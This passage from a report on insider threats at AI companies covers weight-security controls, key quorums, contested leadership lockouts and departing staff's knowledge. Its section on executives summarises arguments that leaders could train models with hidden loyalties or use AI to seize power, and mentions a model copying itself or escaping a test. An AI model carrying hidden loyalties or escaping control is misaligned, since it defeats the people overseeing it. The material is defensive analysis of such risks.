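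| Egress limit | Copying | Anyone who can remove the limit |
| Encryption in use | Copying | Whoever controls the signed code |
| Protected logs | Copying, sabotage and misuse, through deterrence and detection | Harm that is over before anyone looks |
| Recoverable backups | Sabotage; refusal to hand over control, if the company holds the keys | Another copy to steal |

Encryption and egress limits do little to stop someone with working access from misusing a model, because the system is designed to answer questions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, access given to a contractor let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Limiting how much each account can ask would help somewhat. None of these safeguards can erase what people remember, though they can reduce how much people learn.

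### What the controls cost

These controls slow research. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, and RAND accepts that SL4 requires much larger sacrifices than SL3. Even SL3 rules out popular debugging tools that expose the full weights. If a researcher needs to make five successive changes to the code that guards the weights, and each must wait 24 hours, a day's work takes about five days.

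SL5 would be far more burdensome. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding on any system with direct access to the most sensitive weights, so researchers would have to test and sign every program before running it there. Each such system would stay within one building, and large amounts of data would move between buildings on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that these limits may make it impossible to train a model across several sites. A company could fall behind its rivals if it were the only one to adopt the rules.

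The usual reply is that the same controls also stop outsiders. A hacker who steals an engineer's password gets that engineer's permissions, but also faces the same egress limit and need for a second approval. RAND makes this point about SL3, and Thiergart and colleagues add that defences against hostile states largely overlap with those against an AI model that tries to copy itself. On this view, a company that already guards against spies spends little extra to protect itself from its own staff.

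This reply is convincing for egress limits, encryption and having fewer copies, which work the same way no matter who is using the login. It is less convincing for background checks and close monitoring of employees, which do less against outsiders and may create the resentment they are supposed to detect. It also fails for two-party approval during a leadership dispute, which can turn a whole group against the company in a day, while outside hackers rarely control several senior people at once.

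### Quorums and walkouts

A quorum extends the two-party idea to larger groups by setting a minimum number of key holders who must act together, written k of n. In a 3-of-7 scheme, any three of the seven key holders can unlock something, but two cannot.

One way to build this, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses a parabola. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. The company picks a random parabola whose height at zero is the secret key and gives each holder a different point on it. Any three holders can then combine their points to calculate the key. Real systems use a special arithmetic that ensures two points reveal nothing about the key. Another way is to store the key in a secure device that uses it only after three approved logins.

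After a dismissal, a company can cancel a login immediately, but a point on the curve still works if the former employee has kept it at home. The company has to encrypt the data again with a new key and issue new points. Even then, the old points would unlock any copy of the data that someone took before the change.

Suppose that in a walkout each of the seven holders leaves independently with probability 0.9. The chance that j of them stay is C(7, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(7−j), where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j from seven. Nobody stays 47.8 percent of the time, one person stays 37.2 percent of the time, and two stay 12.4 percent of the time. The company therefore keeps at least three holders only 2.6 percent of the time, while the group that leaves includes at least three 99.98 percent of the time.

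About 97 percent of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023, so a departure rate of 0.9 is less extreme than it may sound. Changing the number of holders needed does not solve the problem.

| Holders needed, out of seven | Company keeps a quorum | People leaving have a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | Almost always |
| 2 | 15% | Almost always |
| 3 | 2.6% | 99.98% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 97% |
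| 7 | 0.00001% | 48% |

A low quorum lets the people leaving unlock almost anything, while a high one locks the company out. If the quorum is three of seven people, both sides have one when the group splits four to three. In this example, the people leaving have a quorum nearly every time the company keeps one. Requiring four people prevents this overlap but cuts the company's chance of keeping a quorum to about one in 370.

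Real departures are correlated, because people follow friends and managers or wait to see what others do. In the most extreme case, all seven leave together with probability 0.9 and all stay with probability 0.1. The company then keeps its quorum 10 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent if departures were independent. It does so only when nobody leaves, and in the other 90 percent of cases it has no key holders.

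The effect is more serious for a company that designs its quorum in calm times. Suppose it estimates that each of its seven holders has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given period. If they decide independently, five or more will leave, and the company will lose its quorum, about once in 5,700 periods. If they all stay or leave together, the company will lose its quorum once in ten periods. A quorum that looks very safe under the assumption of independence may be fragile because all seven holders have the same boss.

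People who leave are not necessarily willing to steal. Suppose each of the seven independently has a 1 percent chance of being willing to help copy the weights. If any one of them could do it alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 6.8 percent. If three have to agree, the chance is about 0.003 percent. Requiring a quorum can therefore protect the weights even if all seven walk out. The protection shrinks if a trusted leader persuades the whole group that the copy rightfully belongs to them.

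The company is more likely to lose its own access than to have its weights copied. Copying requires several people to do something wrong, but they can lock the company out just by not responding. Two-party rules and quorums offer good protection against a single insider, some protection against a group that has not agreed to steal the weights, and very little against a group that has agreed to.

### Keys outside the company

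RAND's ban on key recovery at SL5 makes this worse. If the company followed it and used the 3-of-7 scheme, the walkout above would have a 97 percent chance of leaving the company unable to decrypt its own weights without help from people who had left. The ban makes sense if the company mainly fears a foreign intelligence service, which would look for a recovery route, but it is a poor fit when the company's leaders are fighting each other.

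The simplest remedy is an emergency account, a powerful account that nobody uses in normal times, with its credentials sealed in a safe or split between people. Any login to it should alert staff outside the infrastructure team. If the head of infrastructure refuses to hand over a password, the emergency account helps only if that person does not also control it and someone has tested it recently.

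Key escrow places a key, or part of one, with an outside party such as a law firm or a specialist company. Suppose outsiders hold three of the seven keys and never join the walkout, while the four employees who hold the rest each leave with probability 0.9, as before. If any three keys are enough to recover the weights, the company can always do so with the outsiders' help. But there is a 95 percent chance that at least three of the four employees leave, so the people leaving would usually have enough keys to recover the weights too.

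The company could instead require approval from two employees and one outsider. Employees who leave could then do nothing without an outsider's approval. But the company would need at least two of its four employees to stay, which happens only 5 percent of the time.

No single rule works for both purposes, so it makes sense to use a different rule for each. Copying weights out of the protected systems could require two employees and an outsider, so the people leaving could not make a copy by themselves. Restoring a backup into those systems could require all three outsiders and no employees, so the company could recover even if every employee with a key had left. The outsiders could conspire, but they would gain little if they could only restore weights to a place the company controls.

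Outside key holders have to be reachable at nights and on weekends, and a company that sees them only once a year may find that one has lost the key. They also need to be neutral. Microsoft would have been an awkward choice for OpenAI in 2023 because it was offering jobs to the people who were threatening to leave. A law firm that depends on the chief executive for its fees might have a similar conflict of interest.

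An outside holder also has to know who has authority to act for the company. If the board asks for a backup and the chief executive says the board has no authority, the holder could reasonably refuse to act for either. Refusing to copy anything is a safe default because the weights stay where they are, but refusing to restore a backup is not safe, because a company without working models may lose customers every day until somebody settles who is in charge.

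## Who may order a lockout when leadership is contested?

A company's own security team, unlike an outside key holder, usually can't wait while the company works out who is in charge. Suppose the board votes at 11:30 to dismiss the chief executive, who replies that the vote was invalid because one director never received notice of the meeting. By 11:45 the head of security has an email from the board's chair asking to have the chief executive locked out, and another from the chief executive asking to have the chair and the head of infrastructure locked out. A day earlier, the head of security would probably have obeyed either of them.

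### What the law settles

Company law usually settles who is in charge, though slowly. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board appoints the chief executive and can normally dismiss them without giving a reason. A contract may entitle the executive to compensation, but it rarely guarantees the job. Shareholders elect the directors, so an executive who controls enough votes can replace the board, but the board's decision stands until that happens.

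A company's charter and bylaws set the procedure, such as how much notice directors get and how many must attend, so disputes tend to be about whether a particular vote followed the rules. Delaware's Court of Chancery can decide who validly holds an office, and in the meantime it can order both sides to leave things as they are. It is fast for a court but can still take months. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court upheld the surprise dismissal of Eldon Klaassen, chief executive of the software company Allegro Development, 16 months after the vote, though seven of those months passed before he sued.

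A company's bylaws may let the chair call an emergency meeting, but they rarely cover passwords, and there may be no record of who holds the top-level login to the cloud account. The cloud provider ordinarily takes instructions from whoever can log in, and would want paperwork before following anyone else's. The people who hold passwords and keys may therefore decide whose orders take effect for some hours or days, even though they have no right to decide who runs the company.

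### Arm China and the company seal

Arm China was a joint venture between Arm, a British chip designer owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, and Chinese investors led by the firm Hopu. On 4 June 2020 its board voted seven to one to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Semiconductor Heist of the Century*. Sources told Caixin that Wu had set up an investment fund without the board's knowledge, according to its article *SoftBank's Arm Ltd Says China CEO Fired for Serious Irregularities* (2020). Wu denied any conflict of interest and disputed that the board had dismissed him, according to PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage*.

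Wu stayed in control because he held the company's seal, or chop, a stamp that works in China much as an authorised signature does elsewhere. The official business register also still listed him as Arm China's legal representative, the person who acts in the company's name. Caixin reported that holding the seal would let him block changes to the register. The board had just dismissed Wu, but it could not easily register a successor without his help.

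Arm complained that Wu had "refused to relinquish the company chop and step down", as Che reported in the South China Morning Post. By late July, Wu had reportedly hired his own security guards and was keeping representatives of the board and of Arm off the premises (Manners, 2020, *Arm China asks Beijing government to intervene in row with Arm UK*). Arm said the board was working with Chinese government officials to resolve the matter, and Arm China, which Wu still controlled, asked Beijing to intervene.

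The deadlock lasted until April 2022, when Arm sought new registration documents and a new seal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*. On 29 April, Arm (2022) announced that the board had unanimously appointed two co-chief executives and that the Shenzhen authorities had registered one of them, Renchen Liu, as legal representative. Wu was still refusing to leave the following week, as ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed* reported, but he was no longer the registered legal representative.

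The board and Wu each had some legal authority. Wu kept his because banks and government offices treat a company's registered legal representative as speaking for it, and he also kept practical control. To resolve this, Arm stopped relying on Wu to return the old seal and asked the authorities to recognise a new one, much as a company would replace a lost signing key. An AI company with a foreign subsidiary could face the same problem if local registration makes one executive hard to remove.

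### San Francisco and the network passwords

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in the department that ran San Francisco's computer network. According to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), all the network engineers could at first access the settings of the city's new fibre-optic network, but from spring 2007 only Childs had administrative access. His manager, Herbert Tong, saw the danger but did not confront him, hoping Childs would soon finish the work and move to another project. When Childs took extended leave, he left Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to show that he had not used the passwords.

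In 2008 Childs refused direct instructions to share the passwords. He told a coworker that the department could not touch him because he had "the keys to the kingdom", a remark he later called a joke. In June he confronted a security manager who was taking inventory of the equipment, and she locked herself in an office. The city then spent several weeks planning how to reassign him and get the passwords.

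A colleague phoned Childs on 9 July to warn him, just before managers brought him into a meeting. The managers asked for the passwords over a speakerphone so that data centre staff could test them immediately, and Childs gave wrong ones. A police inspector told him that refusing could be a crime, but he still withheld the correct passwords. The city put him on leave, and he left with a city laptop and a backup of the network's settings. Police arrested him three days later. On 21 July, he gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, through his lawyer.

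The network kept running for those 12 days, but nobody could maintain or repair it. The city also postponed work on the data centre's power supply, because Childs had configured the main devices so that a power cut would erase their settings. Consultants and staff time cost the city about $866,000. A jury convicted Childs of denying computer services to an authorised user, and the court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $1.5 million.

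Childs argued that this was an employment dispute, that he was protecting the network from lax managers, and that nobody else in the department was competent enough to count as an authorised user. He had a point about the meeting, since three experts testified that it was unwise to give out an administrator's password over a speakerphone. But he had lied to his managers and made recovery harder the day before the meeting and again that morning. The appeal court upheld his conviction.

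That ruling matters to AI companies because several of the largest are in California. An engineer there may risk prosecution by refusing a valid order to hand over control, but obeying an invalid order may help someone take over the company. Childs's conviction is a poor guide to how a court would treat an engineer who openly pauses and asks for proof of authority, because Childs's conduct was far worse. He testified that he chose the mayor for the handover because he wanted to be able to prove it had happened. If the city had offered him a private, witnessed handover on 9 July, it would at least have removed his best excuse.

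### Ruby Central and the cloud account

RubyGems.org is the public library from which programmers download add-ons for the Ruby programming language. Ruby Central, a nonprofit, runs it with paid contractors and volunteers known as maintainers. In June 2025 one of the contractors, André Arko, resigned from an advisory role in protest at a speaker at Ruby Central's conference but kept a paid job answering emergency alerts. In August a second engineer, Samuel Giddins, gave notice, and the two launched a separate Ruby tool. Ruby Central wanted to end both engineers' access to its production systems, which serve the public.

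*RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on interviews, chat messages and access logs. Richard Schneeman, the developer who wrote it, is not neutral because he joined Ruby Central's open source committee after the dispute, but the report does include several of Ruby Central's own mistakes.

Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, could not remove anyone himself. Five people, including Arko and Giddins, had top-level control of the project's account on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Haught asked another of the five, Hiroshi Shibata, to make the change.

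| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 September | Shibata gives Haught top-level control and takes it from Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde, earlier than Haught intended. |
| 14 September | Arko says he will find someone to restore his permissions whether or not Ruby Central approves. |
| 16 September | Shibata restores all three at Ruby Central's request. |
| 18 September | The board decides to end Arko's and Giddins's production access. Haught means to reduce some GitHub permissions but accidentally removes four people from the account altogether. |
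| 19 September | Someone uses the top-level cloud login to change its password. |
| 30 September | Arko tells Ruby Central that he still has access, and it regains control about an hour later. |

Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025) reports that on 18 September the organisation emailed Arko that it had removed his production access. It closed his personal login but did not change the shared password for the root user, which has almost unlimited control of Ruby Central's Amazon cloud account. About ten and a half hours later, someone logged in as root, changed that password and reduced authorised users' permissions. Ruby Central called this an unsuccessful attempt to lock its staff out.

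In his reply, *The RubyGems “security incident”*, Arko (2025) gives a different reason for much the same events. The team had lost its permissions, got them back six days later and then lost them again, and within the hour Haught had apologised and promised to repair the damage. Arko, the engineer on call, feared that someone had hacked the accounts, so he locked down the cloud account. He left it registered to a Ruby Central email address so that the organisation could recover it, and he stopped once he understood that the removals were genuine. He wrote that in late September he was alarmed to discover that his access still worked, and that he reported it.

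Ruby Central had given Arko confusing signals. Its 18 September email did not mention the GitHub changes, and Haught described part of the removal as a mistake. But the 18 September email also told Arko that the board had been consulted, his production access had ended and on-call work was paused. Haught's apology, which schneems reproduces more fully than Arko does, attributed the action to the board. Even if Arko suspected that a hacker had written both emails, he could have phoned a director. By his own account, he concluded within a few days that the removals were legitimate, yet Ruby Central did not hear from him about the root login until 30 September.

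Ruby Central also handled the matter poorly. It did not notice for more than 11 days that its root password had stopped working. On 5 October Arko reported that other shared credentials still worked. He says the organisation had removed him from one shared password store but not from the one the operators used. Ruby Central took more than three days to answer his first email. According to Arko, its lawyer then accused him of a federal crime.

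The two sides also disagree about a financial proposal. Ruby Central had decided to stop paying for backup on-call cover, and Arko's consultancy offered to provide it free in exchange for the site's access logs. Ruby Central objected that the logs contained personal information such as IP addresses. Arko replied that he wanted only information about companies, not personal data. Nobody has shown that he copied any data. Ruby Central found no evidence that he had, but a later independent audit was inconclusive because logs were missing, according to a summary in daily.dev's *A Message from the Ruby Central Board*.

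It was harder to say who had authority over the GitHub account than over the cloud account. Ruby Central ran the service and thought it needed control of the code the service depended on. The maintainers thought that people earned control by contributing code, and that existing administrators should choose new ones. Fifteen developers, most of them long inactive, lost their team permissions. Ellen Dash, who had been active that year, resigned and wrote that Ruby Central had acted "with no explanation" (quoted in the forum thread *Ruby on Rails in danger?*). In all, six paid contributors quit. Brockmeier (2025) reported in *The RubyGems.org takeover* that the code passed on 17 October to the team that develops the Ruby language.

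### How long authority and control diverged

| Dispute | Legal authority | Practical control | How long they diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm China | The board, although Wu was still the registered representative | Wu, through the seal and the premises | Nearly 23 months |
| San Francisco | The city | Childs, the only person with the passwords | 12 days after his reassignment |
| Ruby Central's cloud account | Ruby Central | Whoever had changed the root password | About eleven and a half days |
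| RubyGems' GitHub account | Disputed | The maintainers at first, then shared, then Ruby Central | No court decided |

How quickly each organisation regained control depended little on the strength of its legal case. San Francisco plainly owned its network, but Childs had blocked the usual ways of recovering it. Arm China's board had to wait for a change in a government register. Ruby Central began recovering its account at 18:20 on 30 September and had it back at 18:24, because it still controlled the address the account was registered to. An AI company should therefore put cloud accounts, internet domains and hardware contracts in the name of the company and an office, such as the company secretary, rather than an individual. It should also test whether somebody else can recover them.

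### Executives as insiders

Wu, Childs and Arko all faced removal. An executive who is still in office may be more dangerous, because staff have good reason to treat the executive's orders as valid. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, 2025) that the leaders of an AI company could use its systems to seize power over a country. In the past, anyone attempting this needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

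The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could train a model to serve one person's interests and hide this from users and testers. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. A chief executive with a loyal researcher might be able to do this secret training, and the danger would last after the executive left, since closing the executive's accounts would not change the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to check models for hidden loyalties, record how staff use the strongest models, and prevent anyone from controlling those models alone.

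One objection is that nobody is known to have tried this, so the argument rests on forecasts about AI and politics. Another is that AI companies still depend on their staff. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman, and he was reinstated within days. Companies may depend less on staff as AI does more of the work.

A commenter on the paper argued that a leader who relied on AI to seize power could not easily use people to keep the AI in check, and so might make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. This risk gives a prudent executive a reason not to try, but it also means that a less prudent executive's attempt could end even worse than intended.

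Limits on executives also give more power to other people. If the security team can refuse the chief executive, someone on that team can decide, as Childs did, that nobody above them is competent. Giving the board this power only helps if the directors are more trustworthy than the executive. An executive may also need to act quickly, for example to stop a model that has escaped from a test.

These objections weigh against the more ambitious claims, but they leave a good case for modest limits. One executive should be able to stop a model without waiting for anyone. But that executive should need approval from someone who does not report to them before getting a copy of the weights, retraining a model in secret, switching off the logs or locking out the people who check such things. A company needs these rules even if its chief executive would do nothing worse than take a copy of the weights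 to another job.

### Lockouts that silence critics

A lockout can also be abusive, because it takes away an employee's documents just when the employee may need them to show that a warning was justified, and it gives colleagues a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 still disagree about whether those dismissals had this effect.

Fear of losing money can also keep people quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI gave way after press coverage. The paper also describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating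 against a male colleague, which she denies. The paper notes that outsiders can rarely prove which explanation is true.

California's governor signed SB 53, an AI safety law, in September 2025. According to the text published by FindLaw, the law bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's safety and transparency rules. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report and must make it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside research groups.

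If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This gives an honest company another reason to close accounts the same way for everyone who leaves, because it could then cite a standing rule to explain the lockout. It would still have to justify the dismissal. A judge can also order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to think the company broke the law, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend that order. But the law still allows a company to discipline someone for conduct unrelated to the report, and it does not guarantee a dismissed engineer continued administrator rights.

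Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. That exception would matter if a report accused a chief executive who then ordered a lockout. But if the channel uses the company's ordinary login, a locked-out employee can't read the updates, and an administrator might work out who wrote the report. An outside firm could run the channel to avoid both problems.

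The protection has large gaps, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear how many people that covers, though it might include security staff, because theft of weights that causes harm counts as a critical safety incident. The law does not cover contractors or board members, so it would not protect a director whose colleagues force them out after a safety warning. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee who sues can also win damages.

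Federal proposals would go further. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without requiring the danger to meet SB 53's threshold for deaths or damage. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding similar rules, which would also cover contractors, to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the Grassley bill the strongest proposal but want Congress to close several gaps. Congress had passed none of these measures when they wrote in August 2026.

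### A freeze before a decision

Someone might order a lockout to retaliate, which is a reason to have someone else review it first. But Muneeb Akhter began deleting databases about six minutes after he lost his job, which is too little time for an outside reviewer to hear both sides.

The case for suspending someone before investigating is strong for the few people who control weights, backups or permissions, and much weaker for critics who can only read documents and query models. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly suspending the head of infrastructure for a day costs $1 million in lost work, while sabotage by that person would cost $1 billion. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of sabotage that day is above one in 1,000. For a safety researcher who could do at most $10 million of damage, and whose mistaken suspension would also cost $1 million, the chance would have to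 be above one in ten.

A head of security who receives contradictory emails from rival leaders could follow a rule the company agreed on before the dispute. The rule would temporarily suspend the privileged accounts of both sides' leaders. It would block anyone from copying weights, deleting data or changing permissions, and put named caretakers in charge of training runs and public services. Neither side would gain much by ordering the lockout first, because both would lose the same powers. Neither could use the rule to remove the safety team or the staff who monitor the logs.

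A freeze only works if people can undo it. On 18 September, Haught thought he was reducing permissions, but the people he removed could return only by accepting a new invitation, and by then some of them no longer wanted to. schneems suggests that administrators announce each sensitive change to colleagues before making it, so that someone can object. Everyone affected should also learn what has changed, why, and whom to ask about it. Arko said he feared hacked accounts, and an emailed order could come from one, so the head of security should confirm the order by calling a number already on file and asking for the signed board resolution.

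When leadership is contested, someone has to decide, perhaps within a day, whose orders the staff should follow until a court rules. A retired judge, or a lawyer who does no other work for the company, could do this if the board appoints them in advance and the chief executive's employment contract includes the arrangement. The decision-maker would need a deputy and would check only whether the vote followed the bylaws and whether the freeze should continue. The board probably could not transfer its legal powers to this person, so either side could still go to court. Even so, an independent decision would give the staff a better reason than loyalty for following one side's orders.

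Preserving records helps whichever side is telling the truth. American courts expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, as it nearly always can in a contested dismissal. The company should suspend accounts instead of deleting them, switch off automatic deletion of old messages, and copy the logs to storage that neither side can alter. The reviewer also needs permission to read those logs. Haught and his committee could not see the GitHub account's audit records until he gained top-level control of the account, which was the power in dispute.

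The company should also keep its own access to any account it suspends. On 18 September Ruby Central asked Arko to transfer two outside services to Haught. Arko replied that he couldn't because Ruby Central had disabled the account he needed.

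## What do departing staff take in their heads?

People still remember what they know after their accounts are suspended. A researcher who spent two years improving a company's training methods can explain the best of them to a new employer in one conversation, and the old employer may never find out. The same researcher may be the only person who knows why the training software restarts machines in a certain order. That knowledge is of little use to a rival, but the old employer may badly need it after the researcher leaves.

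### Why ideas are harder to contain than files

A company can keep its weights in a few places and count the copies, but its methods are spread across source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on them. In July 2026 RAND followed its report on weights with one about protecting methods, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report covers techniques for training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it more cheaply or effectively, but not weights, raw data or general knowledge that is already public.

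Some of the most valuable ideas are very short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which someone could have leaked in a phone call. A complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to memorize. They found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to protect. Knowing what does not work is also valuable because it saves a rival from paying for the same failed experiments.

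Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Using the technique requires computers, data and engineers. A criminal gang would struggle to get these, but departing AI executives often join or found another AI company, which may have all three.

### How RAND judged the risk

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten in person and ten separately, and RAND also interviewed eight experts individually. For each way of obtaining insights, the experts judged, yes or no, whether attackers of different abilities could use it and whether defences could reduce the risk. RAND combined the answers into five-point scores, then compared the scores for attackers and defences to see where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict.

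The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining insights without permission. RAND carried 38 over from its work on weights and added six. Three of the new ones involve spying on people at work: from outside the building, with devices hidden inside it, or over someone's shoulder. Another uses poisoned training data to make a model leak secrets. The last two are drawing secrets out of employees in conversation and obtaining them from former employees.

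The experts considered former employees a feasible source for every class of attacker, even amateurs. That is plausible, since an amateur only has to find someone willing to talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary.

This finding is weaker than it looks from the numbers. A score built from yes-or-no answers probably measures how many experts agreed more than how easy an attack is. Three of the participants specialised in human spying, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group may have known more about recruiting informants than about how ideas move between laboratories. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix does not contain them. Its one example of the danger from former employees is a man charged with uploading his employer's files, which is a different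 problem from staff leaving with knowledge in their heads. RAND's experts reasonably judge that leaks from memory are easy, but they do not estimate how often such leaks happen.

### Limiting what one person knows

RAND proposes five levels of protection for insights, matched to the same classes of attacker as its levels for weights. At the lowest level, staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights. The second level adds an exit procedure much like NIST's, in which the company also gets confirmation that the departing employee has returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their continuing obligations.

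Only the reminder covers what departing staff remember, and it works only on people who intend to comply. It could still prevent accidental leaks, especially if a manager goes through real examples of what the company has and hasn't published. In an abrupt dismissal, that conversation may never happen, or the person may be too angry to listen.

Compartmentalisation does more, because it limits what people learn in the first place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company that has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Dr Chen, who chooses its training data, needs to know how the method depends on the data.

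| Level | What Dr Chen receives |
|---|---|
| No compartments | The whole recipe, pasted into a chat channel that dozens of people can read |
| 2 | A summary from the other team's leader, who decides what she needs |
| 3 | A cleaned-up summary, sent through a logged channel between two code-named groups |
| 4 | The same summary after two people approve it, with a hidden marker identifying her copy |
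| 5 | A summary carried by hand from a separate facility, whose staff she cannot identify |

If Dr Chen leaves for a rival, even the second level greatly limits what she can tell them. She can describe how the method responds to different data, but not the method itself. This protection was in place before anyone knew she would leave, and a dispute over her dismissal cannot weaken it.

Compartments do much less to limit what the people at the centre of leadership disputes know. A chief scientist has to compare research projects, move staff between them and decide which results go into the next model. Someone who sees only summaries could do some of that, but probably not well. RAND acknowledges a similar difficulty at its highest security level, which allows staff in the most sensitive groups to belong to only one, even though AI research often requires people to combine ideas from several.

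At level 4 the company also reviews employees' publications and restricts their foreign travel, and at level 5 it bans remote work on sensitive methods and may require staff to live on site. RAND's experts agreed that compartments were essential but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile. If only one AI company imposed them, it could lose the researchers whose knowledge it wanted to keep.

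### What is a year of knowledge worth?

RAND cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Suppose a rival planning a $100 million training run hires someone who knows methods 12 months ahead of its own. At that rate, the newer methods would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. The rival could get the same result for about $35 million, but it would more likely spend the full $100 million and get a better model.

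This knowledge loses value while the new hire waits out enforced leave. If the rival's own methods improve at the same pace as the former employer's, six months of leave cuts a 12-month lead to six months.

| Leave before starting | Remaining lead | Reduction in computing | Saving on the $100 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 2.8 times | $65 million |
| 3 months | 9 months | 2.2 times | $54 million |
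| 6 months | 6 months | 1.7 times | $41 million |
| 12 months | None | None | Nothing |

If the researcher earns $2 million a year, six months of paid leave costs the old employer $1 million and reduces the rival's saving by about $24 million. The old employer gains less than its rival loses, but paid leave still looks cheap when it is limited to a few people with very valuable knowledge.

The eight-month figure is uncertain. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which gave a range of about five to 14 months. Across that range, a 12-month lead would save between $45 million and $81 million. RAND also cites a more recent rate, still about threefold a year, from *The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 paper by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues. That paper covers the falling cost of running models, which is not the same as the cost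 of training them.

A field's average progress is also a poor measure of what one person knows. If four equally important techniques produced the year's gain and the new hire knows one of them, the factor falls from 2.8 to 1.3 and the saving to $23 million. Actual progress is uneven. Another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gain it could explain between 2012 and 2023 to the switch to transformers, and finds that the benefit depends on how much computing power a developer uses. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, so other developers could adopt it without hiring Google's staff.

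The estimate leaves out failed experiments, which may make it too low. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model, but that figure excluded its earlier research and tests. Analysts cited by RAND put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. A new hire who can say which experiments to skip might save a company more than the final run costs.

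### What the law can stop

Confidentiality agreements are the most common legal protection. They forbid a person from disclosing or using the employer's secrets, usually indefinitely, but they generally cannot cover public information or the ordinary skill someone gains by doing a job. An employer that sues under one has to show what the person disclosed, which is difficult if it was a remark in a meeting at another company.

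Trade-secret law applies even without such an agreement. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. RAND's compartments and labels could help a company prove it took those steps. The act also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

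A trade secret can remain protected even when someone carries it only in memory. Washington State's Supreme Court held in 1999 that an insurance agent who had memorised a client list was no freer to use it than one who had copied it. But a court has to distinguish the secret from the person's general expertise, which is harder for a training technique than for a list of names. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids courts from barring someone from a job. Any conditions a judge places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows".

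California goes further and voids nearly all non-compete agreements, which stop people from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. The law makes an exception for people who sell their business, so a founder who sells a company to a rival may still be bound. Since 2024 the state has also refused to recognise non-competes that employees signed elsewhere. Other states' rules vary widely. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally in 2024, but a court struck down the rule and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

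British companies can put departing employees on garden leave, which keeps them on full pay during a notice period but bars them from working or starting another job. Courts also enforce non-competes that apply after employment ends, if they are no broader than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some British staff to non-competes of six months or a year and kept paying them during that time.

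In 1909 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an employer who wrongfully dismisses someone can no longer enforce the contract's restrictions on competing. A British AI company that suddenly dismisses its head of research without the notice or pay the contract requires may therefore free that person to join a rival immediately.

### Copied files in court

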